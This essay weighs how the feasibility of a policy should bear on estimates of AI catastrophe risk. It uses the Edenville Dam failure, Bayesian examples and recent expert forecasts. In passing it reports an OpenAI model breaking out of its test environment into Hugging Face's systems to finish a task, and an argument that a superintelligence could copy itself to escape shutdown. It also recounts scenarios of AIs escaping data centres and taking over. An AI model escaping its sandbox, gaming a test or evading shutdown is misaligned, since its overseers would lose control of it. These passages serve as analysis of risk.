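# How far policy feasibility should affect estimates of AI risk

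## The three questions: how great the danger is, what would reduce it, and what can be adopted

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Policy feasibility concerns whether a measure against the harm would work and whether governments could realistically adopt it. People often mix the two in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One person might hear that only a treaty between the United States and China would keep the world safe, think no such treaty will ever happen, and conclude that the danger is probably exaggerated. Another who has wanted tight control of AI companies for years might find the most alarming forecasts the most convincing. Philosophers, risk analysts and AI forecasters disagree about whether a judgement of what governments can regulate should ever change an estimate of the danger.

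### A dam nobody could afford to fix

The problem is much older than AI and is easier to see in a smaller case. Edenville Dam, an earth embankment built in the 1920s, held back a lake in central Michigan. As early as 1978, engineers recognised that its spillways, the gated openings that let floodwater past a dam, were too small for the extreme flood that regulators would later require it to survive. Larger spillways would have cost $5 million to $10 million, and none of the dam's three owners could raise that by selling its electricity. On 19 May 2020, after heavy but not extreme rain, a section of the embankment gave way in seconds, and the flood destroyed Sanford Dam downstream.

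People living below such a dam face three questions. The first is how likely the dam is to fail and what the flood would do. The second is what would reduce the danger, such as a bigger spillway, a gentler slope on the embankment, a lower lake, or no lake at all. The third is which of those measures could be adopted and paid for.

At Edenville Dam, a mistake about the danger led to mistakes about the remedies. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), the forensic study that the federal regulator commissioned, found that the engineers thought water was very unlikely to rise over the crest. But the gates opened only part of the way, and the yearly chance was above 1 in 200. The dam then failed in a way the engineers had not considered, when loose sand inside a steep stretch of embankment suddenly lost its strength while the water was still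 below the crest. Nobody had analysed the stability of that stretch. Flattening or buttressing the slope would probably have prevented the failure, and the owners could have afforded it, having already done it elsewhere on the same dam. Instead, the regulator and the owners spent years disagreeing about a remedy nobody could pay for, and they overlooked an affordable one because nobody had recognised the weakness it would have fixed.

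### Estimates with a policy built in

The probability that the dam fails depends on what one assumes people will do about it. A *conditional estimate* is the probability of a harm under a stated assumption about policy. If nobody enlarges the spillway, for example, a yearly chance of 1 in 200 compounds to roughly 14% over thirty years. An *overall forecast* is the probability of the harm after accounting for how likely each policy response is. If an engineer thought a new spillway would cut the thirty-year figure to 1%, and gave even odds that someone would build it at once, the overall forecast would be the average of the two figures, 7.5%.

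The 1% and the even odds are invented, but they show the direction in which feasibility changes the overall forecast. If the engineer then learns that nobody will pay for the improvement, that forecast rises from 7.5% to 14%. The conditional estimate for the unimproved dam stays at 14%, because the lack of funding doesn't change how strong the existing embankment is.

An estimate can also fall for two different reasons, which the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes in the case of climate change. People have brought emissions below the path they would otherwise have followed, which made the risk smaller. Scientists have also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and now think it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C. That finding made extreme warming look less likely but did nothing to prevent it. Ord calls the first kind of change causal and the second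 evidential. A new spillway would be causal, while soil samples showing firmly packed earth would be evidential.

AI forecasters publish numbers of all these kinds. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, gave two conditional estimates in a podcast interview that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, and he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, so any overall forecast depends mostly on futures without a deal.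 Taking everything into account, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

Quoting only one of these numbers as "his risk estimate" would mislead. The same is true of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), where the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. One reader could quote 7% and another 75%, yet they might not disagree about the technology at all.

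### What "infeasible" can mean

*Political Feasibility*, by the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, begins by roughly defining a state of affairs as feasible if we could bring it about. For policies, it helps to separate *technical feasibility*, which is whether a policy would work if governments adopted and enforced it, from *political feasibility*, which is whether governments could realistically come to adopt the policy and keep it.

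Kokotajlo considers Plan A strong technically but weak politically. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and he expects the initial monitoring hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars. When his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that the plan needs verification technology that does not yet exist at scale, he disagreed. He said inspectors could go to the data centres today, put their hands on the chips and check that they are cold and switched off, though leaving them idle would be very expensive. A critic might dispute the engineering, the politics or both, but each dispute calls for different evidence.

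A policy can be adopted and still fail. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption and implementation as separate phases, often with a gap between the policy on paper and what it achieves. Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A fails after it takes effect, the most likely reason is that regulators approve dangerous systems they sincerely believe are safe. Keeping a policy in place is also hard. His group has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the two governments were already interested in a deal at the start. In roughly two of them, as he recalls, the players restricted computing power for several years but made little progress on safety. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

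"It could never happen" also leaves the obstacle unclear. According to the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, proposals tend to succeed when people see them as technically feasible, compatible with decision makers' values, reasonable in cost and appealing to the public. A proposal can fail on any one of these, and some failures last much longer than others.

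Some measures are hard to enforce. The federal regulator could order Edenville's owner to breach the dam only in an emergency. In 2018 it revoked the owner's licence to generate power, which deprived the owner of revenue but made the dam no safer. A legislature can close a gap like that as quickly as it can pass a law, although the state agency that took over already had the power to order a breach. Where enforcement needs new equipment, the delay depends on how long the engineering takes. Kokotajlo guesses that monitored data centres would take six to eighteen months with a crash programme.

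Whether a safety measure is affordable depends on who pays for it. A small power company could not afford a spillway upgrade, but France and colleagues judge that public ownership would have brought in enough money if it had come many years earlier. The counties and the lakeside residents had enjoyed higher property values and tax revenues without contributing to the dam's upkeep. A local task force was buying the dams and planned to upgrade them when Edenville failed. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, argues more generally that feasibility depends on who is acting. A handful of volunteers can do very little to change American health care, while a senator can make reform more likely by voting for a bill on the floor.

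People may also object to a policy because they think nobody has the right to impose it, even if it is cheap and enforceable. Kokotajlo says his group avoided recommendations that amounted to everyone obeying them forever, which he called politically impossible and a bit arrogant. Convictions about rights and authority do change, though probably more slowly than budgets. Silva cites American support for same-sex marriage, which many opponents rejected on moral grounds. Support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

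Other policies are merely unpopular today. An order to drain Edenville's lake would probably have met fierce local opposition before the flood. Such opposition can turn to support within weeks of a disaster, and turn back almost as fast. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe "windows of opportunity" in which public attention, a workable solution and politicians' motives briefly coincide. Most of these windows close unused, so advocates may need a solution ready in advance. Kokotajlo doubts that anybody knows what will be politically feasible for AI. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know very well what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years.

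These obstacles are mostly what Silva, following Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, calls soft constraints, meaning economic, institutional and cultural facts that make an outcome less likely but that people can overcome. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. The philosopher David Wiens objects that money, motivation and institutional capacity are finite, so hard limits lie behind the soft ones. Silva grants that some do but replies that plenty of soft constraints remain. If that is right, calling a policy "politically infeasible" nearly always means predicting that particular people are unlikely to adopt it for now, and that prediction can be wrong. Silva also concedes that nobody can assess what will be feasible five centuries from now.

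### Believing, saying and recommending

Late on 18 May 2020 and early the next morning, the emergency manager of Midland County, downstream of the Edenville dam, had people evacuated. She did not know that the dam would fail, but she was uneasy about the operator's reports. On one reading of the official emergency plan, she should have waited until the dam collapsed, which it did on the afternoon of 19 May. No deaths were reported. Her decision shows that someone can recommend an action without believing that the worst will happen, since a modest chance of a deadly flood was reason enough to evacuate. Feasibility was properly a factor in when to act. She had a large group of volunteer firefighters available overnight, and many of them would be unavailable in the daytime. That was a good reason to evacuate at once, but it had no bearing on whether the embankment would hold.

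Speaking publicly has its own consequences, since a warning can save lives, cause panic or damage the speaker's credibility. *AI 2040* ends with a far future that alarmed many readers. Part of Kokotajlo now thinks the team should have left that material out, and part of him thinks people need to face it. His hesitation about publishing it does not imply that he is unsure what is likely.

People can also recommend policies they don't expect to be adopted. The plan calls for total research transparency, meaning that AI developers would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably the part least likely to happen, but he advocates it anyway because he thinks it is a good idea. The AI Futures Project calls the whole plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez still found it hard to tell which details were ideals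 and which were concessions to politics, and Kokotajlo admitted that the team could have been clearer. He treats everything in the scenario apart from the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. Some details are still hard to classify. For example, Americans in the scenario receive a larger citizens' dividend than foreigners because the team thought that was realistic, though it would prefer equal payments in the long run.

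### Two suspected errors, and four views

When feasibility affects a risk estimate, one suspected error is to underestimate a danger because no acceptable remedy exists. Psychologists call a closely related error *solution aversion*, which means doubting that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the proposed remedy. The opposite error is to overestimate a danger because one wants the remedy for other reasons. For example, a canoe club that wants the river to run free has a motive to overestimate the danger from the dam.

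Neither error is easy to prove. Edenville's engineers underestimated the flood risk while the remedy was out of reach, which may be an example of shrinking. France and colleagues give another explanation, that the engineers concentrated on the extreme flood in the regulations and did not consider a range of lesser ones. Better evidence of an error would be a conditional estimate that changes when the only news is about the remedy. If someone's estimate of the risk with no new AI rules drops on the day treaty talks collapse, the collapse has probably biased the estimate, unless the talks collapsed because governments had learned something about the danger.

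There are four main views of how to handle these questions. On the *separation view*, risk estimates should depend only on evidence about the danger, so an engineer judging the embankment should ignore the town's budget. A 1983 American report, discussed in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), made a related distinction between assessing risks and managing them its first recommendation. On the *forecasting view*, feasibility belongs in an overall forecast, because whether the town finds the money affects whether it floods. On the *decision-centred view*, the choices that a risk analysis is meant to inform should shape it from the start, so the engineer should first ask what options the town has. On the *policy-first view*, where risk estimates are unreliable, policy should be based on measures that are workable and useful across many outcomes, such as the 2019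 emergency exercise that local emergency managers partly credited for the orderly evacuation.

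## The view that only evidence about the danger should set the estimate

The separation view holds that political facts, such as what a legislature would accept or what two rival governments could agree on, do not make an AI system easier or harder to control. The view is about conditional estimates, so its holders can agree that an overall forecast depends on what people do.

One reason to keep feasibility out of the estimate is that people with different options use the same figure. A senator can vote for a treaty, while an AI company can make its own models safer without one. If an analyst lowers the figure because a treaty looks hopeless, the company gets a number that is too low for its purposes. A senator who takes the lowered figure and then weighs the treaty's poor chances counts the same obstacle twice.

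Feasibility also depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, complains that most policymakers still don't take the danger seriously. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, David Krueger makes a similar complaint about people who accept the danger but judge what is politically possible as if the danger weren't real. If weak support for a treaty lowers the risk estimate, and the lower estimate weakens support further, people can come to dismiss a real danger without ever examining the technology.

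### From "we could never do that" to "it can't be true"

The argument that the separation view exists to block has three steps:

1. If AI threatened human survival, we would need a drastic policy, such as a worldwide ban on more capable systems.
2. Such a ban is impossible, or nobody could tolerate it.
3. So AI does not threaten human survival.

People seldom state the argument this explicitly. More often, someone describes the ban, everyone agrees that it is absurd, and the conversation moves on as though that settled the question.

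Step 2 is the claim that we can't have a ban. The conclusion would follow if the claim were that we don't need one, but people often need things they can't have. A patient with an untreatable cancer needs a cure, and the cancer is no less dangerous because none exists. If astronomers found a planet on course to hit the Earth, the lack of any policy that could stop it would not make a collision less likely.

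A more careful version relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The argument is that if the danger is real, we ought to ban advanced AI. We can't ban it, so we have no duty to, and therefore the danger is not real. This is logically valid, but the first premise conflicts with "ought implies can". If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a real danger creates a duty to ban AI only if a ban is possible. The absence of a duty then shows only that either the danger is not real or a ban is impossible, and the argument already assumes that a ban is impossible. The principle limits what we can blame a government for, so it gives no reason to lower an estimate of the danger.

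The objection that a policy would be intolerable is often a good reason to require more evidence before acting, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk. Krueger, who used to teach at Cambridge, thinks that human extinction is more likely than not on the current path, and has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips. Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, his interview with Krueger, objects that enforcing such limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. He thinks that where basic freedoms are at stake, the burden of proof falls on those who want to intervene. Two people could both put the risk at 10% and still disagree about chip controls, because one thinks 10% is enough to justify them and the other would require 50%. Mattila mostly keeps the two questions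 separate. He grants that a doomsday is possible but says that nobody has yet shown him how it would happen, which is a complaint about the evidence. He would confuse them only if he argued that Krueger's odds must be wrong because chip controls threaten free speech.

*Against Doom & Pause AI*, by Gyges, takes the questions in a better order. It first disputes the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, arguing that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are. It then rejects the claim that a long ban is the only rational response. The argument still has a gap, because a ban might be worth having at a 10% risk as well as at a 99% one, but the essay doesn't use the ban's faults to argue that the risk is lower.

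Other sceptics infer safety from the opposite premise, that stopping AI would be easy. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to avoid a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere before anyone turned it off. Stopping earlier would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to avoid building it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

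At most, then, Pinker and Schmidt show that people can stop AI. That lowers the overall forecast only to the extent that people are likely to stop it, and it doesn't change the estimate for a world in which nobody does. If we could infer that AI is safe both from its being impossible to stop and from its being easy to stop, AI would be safe whatever people could do, which is a good reason to distrust both inferences.

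### Estimates that rise to fit a policy

The same mistake can push an estimate up. Someone might want strict control of AI companies, perhaps because they distrust large corporations, and conclude that the danger is great because the public would not accept strict control otherwise. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this works in city politics, where people call it "policy-based evidence making". When a council considers a new railway, politicians who want it produce optimistic forecasts and their opponents produce pessimistic ones. Each side gets the answer it wants by adjusting its assumptions about how many drivers will switch to trains or how many jobs will appear near the stations. AI forecasts have at least as many adjustable assumptions and far less past data to check them against.

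Critics have accused AI safety advocates and AI companies of something like this for years, though they disagree about which policy the accused want. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the companies want weak rules. He points out that in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law about present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that they then ignored. That September the President of the European Commission repeated the industry's extinction warning and praised voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the law. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* suggests that companies preparing to sell shares gain from making their products sound all-powerful, and that a slower pace would suit them while they struggle to finance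 data centres. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. Others say that the companies want strict rules, which only a few large firms could satisfy.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all of these stories. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also found that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating the risk in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. This is strong evidence that the warnings did not begin as a business plan. It is weaker evidence against the more modest charge that companies now time and word sincere warnings to suit themselves.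 It also does not rule out ordinary self-deception among academics. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises this worry, saying that a large number of experts is a poor substitute for evidence when they all share the usual human biases.

Even if some of the accusations about motives are true, they are not evidence that the risk is low. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt believed rich donors had built the movement against AI risk from the top down. The blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that the agreement of some wealthy people is no argument against the risk. He is right, although their money might be a reason to give less weight to the people they fund. Suppose a researcher's warning raised someone's estimate from 4% to 7%, and it then turned out that the researcher would have said the same whatever the evidence.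 The estimate should go back to 4%, not drop to 1%, because such a warning is not evidence in either direction. Critics who treat a bad motive as evidence of safety make a mistake much like the one they complain of, because they too let something other than evidence about the danger change the estimate.

### When a refusal to act is evidence

Politics can still provide evidence about the danger. A government's refusal to act should lower the estimate if refusal is more likely when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and should leave the estimate unchanged if refusal is equally likely either way.

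The numbers in this example are invented, except for the starting point of 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave about that figure in September 2026 for the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that researchers routinely discuss such odds, some of them far higher. Here, "dangerous" means that AI would cause a catastrophe if governments adopted no new rules. Someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the government would refuse to act if AI is dangerous, and a 70% chance if it is not.

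Now picture 1,000 possible worlds. AI is dangerous in 100 of them, and the government refuses in 60 of those. AI is safe in the other 900, and the government refuses in 630. A person who sees a refusal must be in one of 690 worlds, of which 60 are dangerous. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(dangerous | refusal) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 8.7%

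So the refusal takes the estimate from 10% to 8.7%. By the same reasoning, the estimate rises to 12.9% if the government acts (40 dangerous worlds out of 310). For a refusal to halve the estimate to 5%, it would have to be about twice as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one, and to bring it down to 1%, eleven times as likely. People who dismiss the danger because "governments would have done something by now" are implicitly assuming that governments' decisions depend that strongly on whether the danger is real.

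The refusal can raise the overall forecast even while slightly lowering the estimate of the technology's danger. If new rules would have halved the danger, the overall forecast rises from 8% before the refusal to 8.7% afterwards.

A refusal to restrict AI is most reassuring when the officials know things that outsiders don't and would have acted on bad news. If the staff of a government testing institute examined unreleased models and decided not to restrict them, despite having the power and public support to do so, an outsider should probably take that as a sign that the danger is lower. A refusal by officials who have read only public reports adds very little, because anyone who has read those reports has already taken them into account.

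Many actual refusals have other explanations. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio says that the technology lobby has blocked or weakened attempts at legislation in many countries. A lobby with money at stake would do that whether or not its products were dangerous. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he was concerned about burdening the state's AI companies and hindering innovation. He also argued that smaller models might be just as disruptive, which is a claim about danger but gives little reason to think the danger is low.

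Rivalry between states can even make a government's refusal to slow AI development evidence that AI is dangerous. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because, GZERO Media reports, it might give up America's lead over China. The abilities that would make an AI system dangerous also make it valuable to an army. Bengio notes that the prospect of new first-strike weapons already leads many in the West to reject slowing down. A government might therefore be more likely to refuse if AI is dangerous. If the probability of refusal were 75% in the dangerous world and 70% in the safe one, a refusal would raise the estimate of danger from 10% to 10.6%.

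Commentators can also read too much into a politician's position. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) presents Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as agreeing that existing law, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. Trump did write that the ordinary justice system could catch whatever is bad. But Khan, as Lind quotes her, said that prosecutors can already charge companies over dangerous products and should do so alongside any new efforts. Her statement is about legal powers, and someone who thought extinction likely could fully agree with it.

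### Scoring importance apart from tractability

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often use a version of the separation view when they compare problems. They score each problem on importance (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort people are already making). Multiplying the three scores gives a rough idea of what another dollar or researcher would achieve.

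Suppose that solving the whole AI problem would remove a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that doubling the present effort would solve 1% of the problem. Doubling the effort would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If treaty talks collapse and tractability falls by half, the reduction falls to 0.05 points. AI may well become a lower priority as a result, without anyone lowering their estimate of the danger. An assessor who also halves the importance score because the talks failed will get 0.025 points, which counts the failure twice.

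One limit of the method is that a single tractability score doesn't show which remedy the assessor had in mind. Edenville Dam would have scored very low if the remedy concerned the spillway, which nobody could afford, but quite high if it concerned the slope, which nobody examined. The score also mixes technical with political feasibility, so a low mark might mean that a treaty wouldn't work or that nobody would sign it. Multiplying the scores works only if solving half of a problem does half the good, and a ban that binds every country except the one most likely to build superintelligence may do almost no good. And if an assessor doesn't say whether the importance score rests on a conditional estimate or an overall forecast, feasibility can affect that score unnoticed.

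### The *Persuasion* exchange

In June and July 2026 the online magazine *Persuasion* published two essays on whether to ban superintelligence. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international prohibition. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on AI's social and economic effects, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Both essays mix claims about the danger with claims about the remedy. One way to sort these claims is to ask whether each one, if true, would change the chance of catastrophe in a world with no new rules.

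| | About the danger | About a ban | About both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti in Persuasion | Developers don't understand how their systems work; nobody knows how to control AI far smarter than people | A few firms make the essential chips and machinery; satellites can see large data centres; nuclear agreements set a precedent | Cheaper and smaller hardware may soon make monitoring impossible |
| Kaplan in Persuasion | Intelligence is not measurable; self-improvement levels off; AI has no goals of its own | No test identifies superintelligence; data centres have many uses | AI could produce vaccines against engineered viruses |

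Miotti's point about control, that a technical fix is missing, is evidence about the danger, although it could be read as a claim about remedies. A missing safeguard inside the system makes a catastrophe more likely under any given set of laws, just as a small spillway makes a dam more likely to fail.

Only Kaplan's claims about the danger could lower the estimate, and they vary in strength. He argues that intelligence, like beauty or virtue, is a matter of judgement that nobody can put on one scale. Bengio had already answered such arguments by saying that what matters is what an AI can achieve, whatever one calls it. On self-improvement, Kaplan imagines a programmer who cuts a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make a page arrive before the user asks for it. This example shows that a limit exists, but not that it is anywhere near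 human ability.

Kaplan's best evidence about AI's goals is an incident that July in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploits, and once outside, the model just finished its task. Kaplan takes this as proof that AI does what people ask. But the model broke into another company to cheat on a test, and people don't usually mean that when they ask for a task to be finished. Many arguments for the danger depend only on a system pursuing an assigned goal by means its makers did not intend.

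Even if all of Kaplan's claims about the ban are true, they don't make AI any safer. He says that treating every large data centre as a superintelligence project is like assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. A Persuasion reader commenting on Miotti's essay agreed that nobody outside a building can tell what the scientists inside are making. This is a serious problem for satellite monitoring, but less serious for a treaty that lets inspectors into the building. The lack of a sharp test for superintelligence matters too, but legislators set speed limits without knowing the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous.

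To his credit, Kaplan does not argue that AI must be safe because the treaty is unworkable. After rejecting the treaty, he asks what else might protect people from malevolent AI, and proposes benevolent AI together with regulation of how people use AI. The vaccines he hopes for would reduce the danger by protecting people against engineered viruses, and they would also make a ban more harmful if it delayed them.

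Miotti's warning about hardware is the hardest case for anyone who treats the infeasibility of a ban as a reason to worry less. He thinks that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could let people, possibly including terrorists, build superintelligence with so few resources that no one could monitor them. If he is right, the same advances that increased the danger would also make a ban impossible.

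## The view that forecasts must include what governments will do

People who hold the forecasting view want to know what will probably happen. An estimate that assumes no new rules does not show this, because governments may well adopt some. Whether an AI catastrophe happens depends partly on what governments and companies do beforehand, so a forecast that ignores their response is wrong even if it describes the technology perfectly.

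Toby Ord took this approach in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He wrote that his estimates allow for people taking the risks more seriously in future. They would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, but he thought that assumption would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets, and expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger. With a six-chamber revolver, removing one bullet cuts the risk from one in three to one in six.

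### The formula

For a single policy that governments either adopt or don't, the overall forecast is:

P(harm) = P(policy) × P(harm given policy) + P(no policy) × P(harm given no policy)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 4% with the policy and 20% without it. If the chance of adoption is 50%, the forecast is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the forecast is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.4%.

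As with the unfunded spillway, a policy's infeasibility raises the forecast risk. Someone who learns that a treaty is hopeless should raise their estimate towards 20%, but someone prone to solution aversion lowers it towards zero. The size of the correct change depends on how well the policy would work. Here, every ten-point drop in the policy's chance of adoption adds 1.6 points to the forecast. If the policy were useless, the risk would be 20% with or without it, so its chance of adoption wouldn't affect the forecast.

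Real forecasts need a term for each likely response, including weak versions of the policy and versions that governments later abandon. The phrase "given policy" also needs care, because governments may adopt strict AI rules mainly in worlds where something has already gone badly wrong. Catastrophe could then be fairly common in worlds with strict rules even if the rules always help. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards, but that doesn't mean intensive care kills them. The formula still gives the right forecast, but the gap between 4% and 20% measures what the policy achieves only if worlds with and without it are otherwise alike.

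### Barnett's argument that society would respond

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that in many stories about AI catastrophe, the chance of a serious policy response is implicitly close to zero. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had hosted an international AI safety summit. Barnett noted that both came while AI's economic effects were still tiny, and he expected rules to become stricter as systems became more capable. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. If those rules were the policy in the example above, the forecast would be between 5.6% and 10.4%.

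Barnett thought AI would improve visibly over years, giving people time to study failures in weaker systems. He also thought that officials often listen to experts and that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. One of the works he criticized was a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn, in which one AI model tries to escape its data centre, another hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react far more strongly to harm from a new and poorly understood technology.

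One reader thought the summit's declaration was vague and barely mentioned losing control of AI, and worried that a sensible law might leave a huge gap for models that anyone can download. Others said that campaigners deserved much of the credit for the recent attention, and that the trend could stall or reverse without them. This second objection mattered because Barnett was using his prediction to argue against more public campaigning. He replied that he was predicting the direction of policy, not claiming that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. He also saw little value in predicting what would happen without campaigners, since they would almost certainly act. That is a fair reply for someone who only wants an overall forecast, but a campaigner deciding whether to spend another year on the work needs to know what would happen without it.

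Barnett conceded that governments might write bad rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it a crime to get around copy protection even where the copying was legal. If badly designed AI rules cut the risk only from 20% to 15%, a 90% chance of adoption would lower the forecast only to 15.5%.

Since then, events have supported Barnett's claims about attention more than his claims about rules. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident close to Hobbhahn's story. It was still in the news two months later, when CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* mentioned it along with a July letter in which more than 1,300 AI company staff asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. That September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies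 of gambling with people's lives, and Axios reported that his post had over 110 million views. Within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, the heads of three rival companies had called for a slowdown.

Binding rules have been much slower to arrive. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected the slowdown in September 2026. But in June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that closed just before that order. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order doesn't count as such a restriction, because the models had already been released.

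Barnett's deadline is 2035, so his prediction could still come true. The reversal of Biden's order is evidence against rules steadily getting stricter, but it doesn't support the idea that people would barely notice.

### What published extinction estimates assume

The most quoted estimates of AI risk rarely specify which policies they assume. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades was 10% to 20%, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reports that he said in the same interview that only government regulation could force big companies to do more safety research. He gave no separate figures for the risk with and without that regulation. He has also told Fortune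 that a takeover is more likely if the profit-driven approach continues. He clearly thinks the risk depends on policy, but his range doesn't show how much regulation he expects.

Hinton's range of 10% to 20% also reflects other people's views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in 2024 putting the risk above 50%. He said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows. Those people may all have been assuming different policies.

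This matters when someone uses the figure to argue for action. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomatic forum on AI safety, asks in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* how to make the safer outcome, which Hinton gives 80% to 90% odds, more likely. He proposes cooperation between the United States and China. If Hinton's range assumes no new policy, cooperation would bring the risk below it. If Hinton had already allowed for some cooperation, his range includes part of the benefit, and a failure to cooperate would push the risk above it.

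Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten has the same gap. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). He later added, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. This clarifies which technology he has in mind, but not whether he expects governments to intervene.

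In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the post she quotes. Suppose safeguards would cut the risk by 80% and have a 50% chance of being adopted. If 10% is the risk without safeguards, as Maxwell wrote, the overall forecast is 6%. If 10% is already Hubinger's average over both possibilities, the risk without safeguards is nearly 17%.

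Other experts do state a condition, usually about AI's abilities. In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A treaty that prevented anyone from building such AI would lower the overall forecast without changing that 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a similar result from a 2023 survey, in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

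### Surveys that name a policy

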